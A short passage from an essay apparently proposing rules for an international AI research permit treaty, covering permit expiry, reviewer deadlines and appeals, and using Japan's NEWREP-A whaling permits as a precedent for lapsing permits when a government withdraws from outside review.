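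Expiry dates would make long studies harder. If a permit lapsed halfway through a run, the laboratory might waste the computation it had already done, so the permit should at least cover a complete run unless a safety problem arises.

The rules also have to say what happens if the reviewers miss their own deadline. If silence counts as approval, a slow office puts the public at risk. Refusal is the safer default where an accident could be irreversible, but it holds up researchers, who then need some remedy for delay. Under *Article IV*, governments could appeal against excessive delays.

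An exemption should also end if the sponsor stops accepting review. Japan prevented the Court from reviewing NEWREP-A by changing its declaration on jurisdiction, as The Conversation's *Japan’s whaling gambit shows it’s time to strengthen the rule of science* explains, and it kept issuing permits. An AI treaty could prevent this by making every permit lapse when a government withdraws its consent to outside review.
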